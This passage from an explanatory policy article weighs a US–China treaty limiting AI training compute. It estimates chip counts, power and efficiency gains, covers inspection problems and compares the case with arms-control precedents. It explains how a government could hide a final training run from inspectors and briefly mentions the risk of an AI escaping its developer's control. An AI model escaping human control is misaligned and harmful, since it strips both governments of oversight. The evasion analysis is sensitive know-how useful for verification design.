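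The chips at one such site would be hard to notice in a national total. They make up about one in 500 of the H100e that Chinese companies can use, and a smaller share of the American stock. The difference between Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggled chips would fill more than 140 such sites.

A government planning to exceed the limit could do most of the preparation openly and would have to hide only the final training run. Developing a model takes about ten times as much computing as that run, but each experiment would be far below the limit and therefore legal.

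Better methods would soon make it easier to hide a training run, because the run would need fewer chips. The table shows what a year-long run would take at the efficiency of Colossus 2, and how many chips would produce an equally good model two years later if methods improved sixfold a year.

| Training run | H100s needed | Power, with cooling | H100s for the same ability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
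| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9,100 | 11 MW | 250 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 91,000 | 110 MW | 2,500 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 910,000 | 1.1 GW | 25,000 |

The last column is uncertain, because estimates of progress vary widely and new methods may help small runs less. But even if methods improved only threefold a year, 1,000 H100s would eventually do the work of 9,100. To keep limiting what models can do, the governments would have to lower the threshold every year, until it covered ordinary companies and universities.

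If a country of geniuses takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, nobody could hide the first training run, and a ban would probably work for a few years. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, a ban might only move the training somewhere inspectors aren't looking.

Running the finished model on a large scale would be much harder to hide. A million copies of a model as demanding as today's best would take 1 million to 4 million H100e, which need at least 1.2 GW with cooling. The owner would have to run them in large, known data centres, where inspectors could check which models were in use. The secret site's 9,100 H100s could run only about 2,300 to 9,100 copies. That is far too few for a country of geniuses, but it might be enough to find serious flaws in a rival's computers.

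### Reasons for doubt

The two governments have little trust to build on. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September Trump accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

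Inspections could be dangerous. An inspector who examines a training run might learn how to reproduce the model, and a list of data centres would be useful to anyone planning to sabotage them. The weaker side also has a reason to refuse inspections, because they would reveal how weak it is.

Export controls complicate any deal. Washington could offer China better chips in return for inspections, but it has already bargained over export rules to settle disputes about trade and rare earths. If it gives up chip restrictions for those purposes, it has less to offer for an AI treaty. China might also doubt that any promised supply would last, because Washington blocked the H20 and allowed it again within three months. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

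The November rule on renting may also make checking harder. Chips in foreign data centres are among the easiest for the United States to watch, and Chinese companies that lose access to them will rely more on chips in China, some of which are smuggled.

### What arms control suggests

Both governments would lose if an AI escaped its developer's control, whichever country it came from. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. Trump has dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but his officials negotiated the incident channel. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September steps mattered because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

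Past treaties have worked best where cheating was visible. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's explosions. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, although such weapons are much easier to hide, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Like a biological laboratory, a small training site is easier to hide than a missile silo.

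A treaty on the 1963 model would cover only what both sides can see. It might require governments to declare every AI data centre above 100 MW and let inspectors check what it runs. A data centre just below that size could hold about 84,000 H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2. It could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, but 10²⁸ would take at least a decade. A cheat could link a dozen such sites, but each additional site would increase the chance of detection through satellite images, informants or electricity companies.
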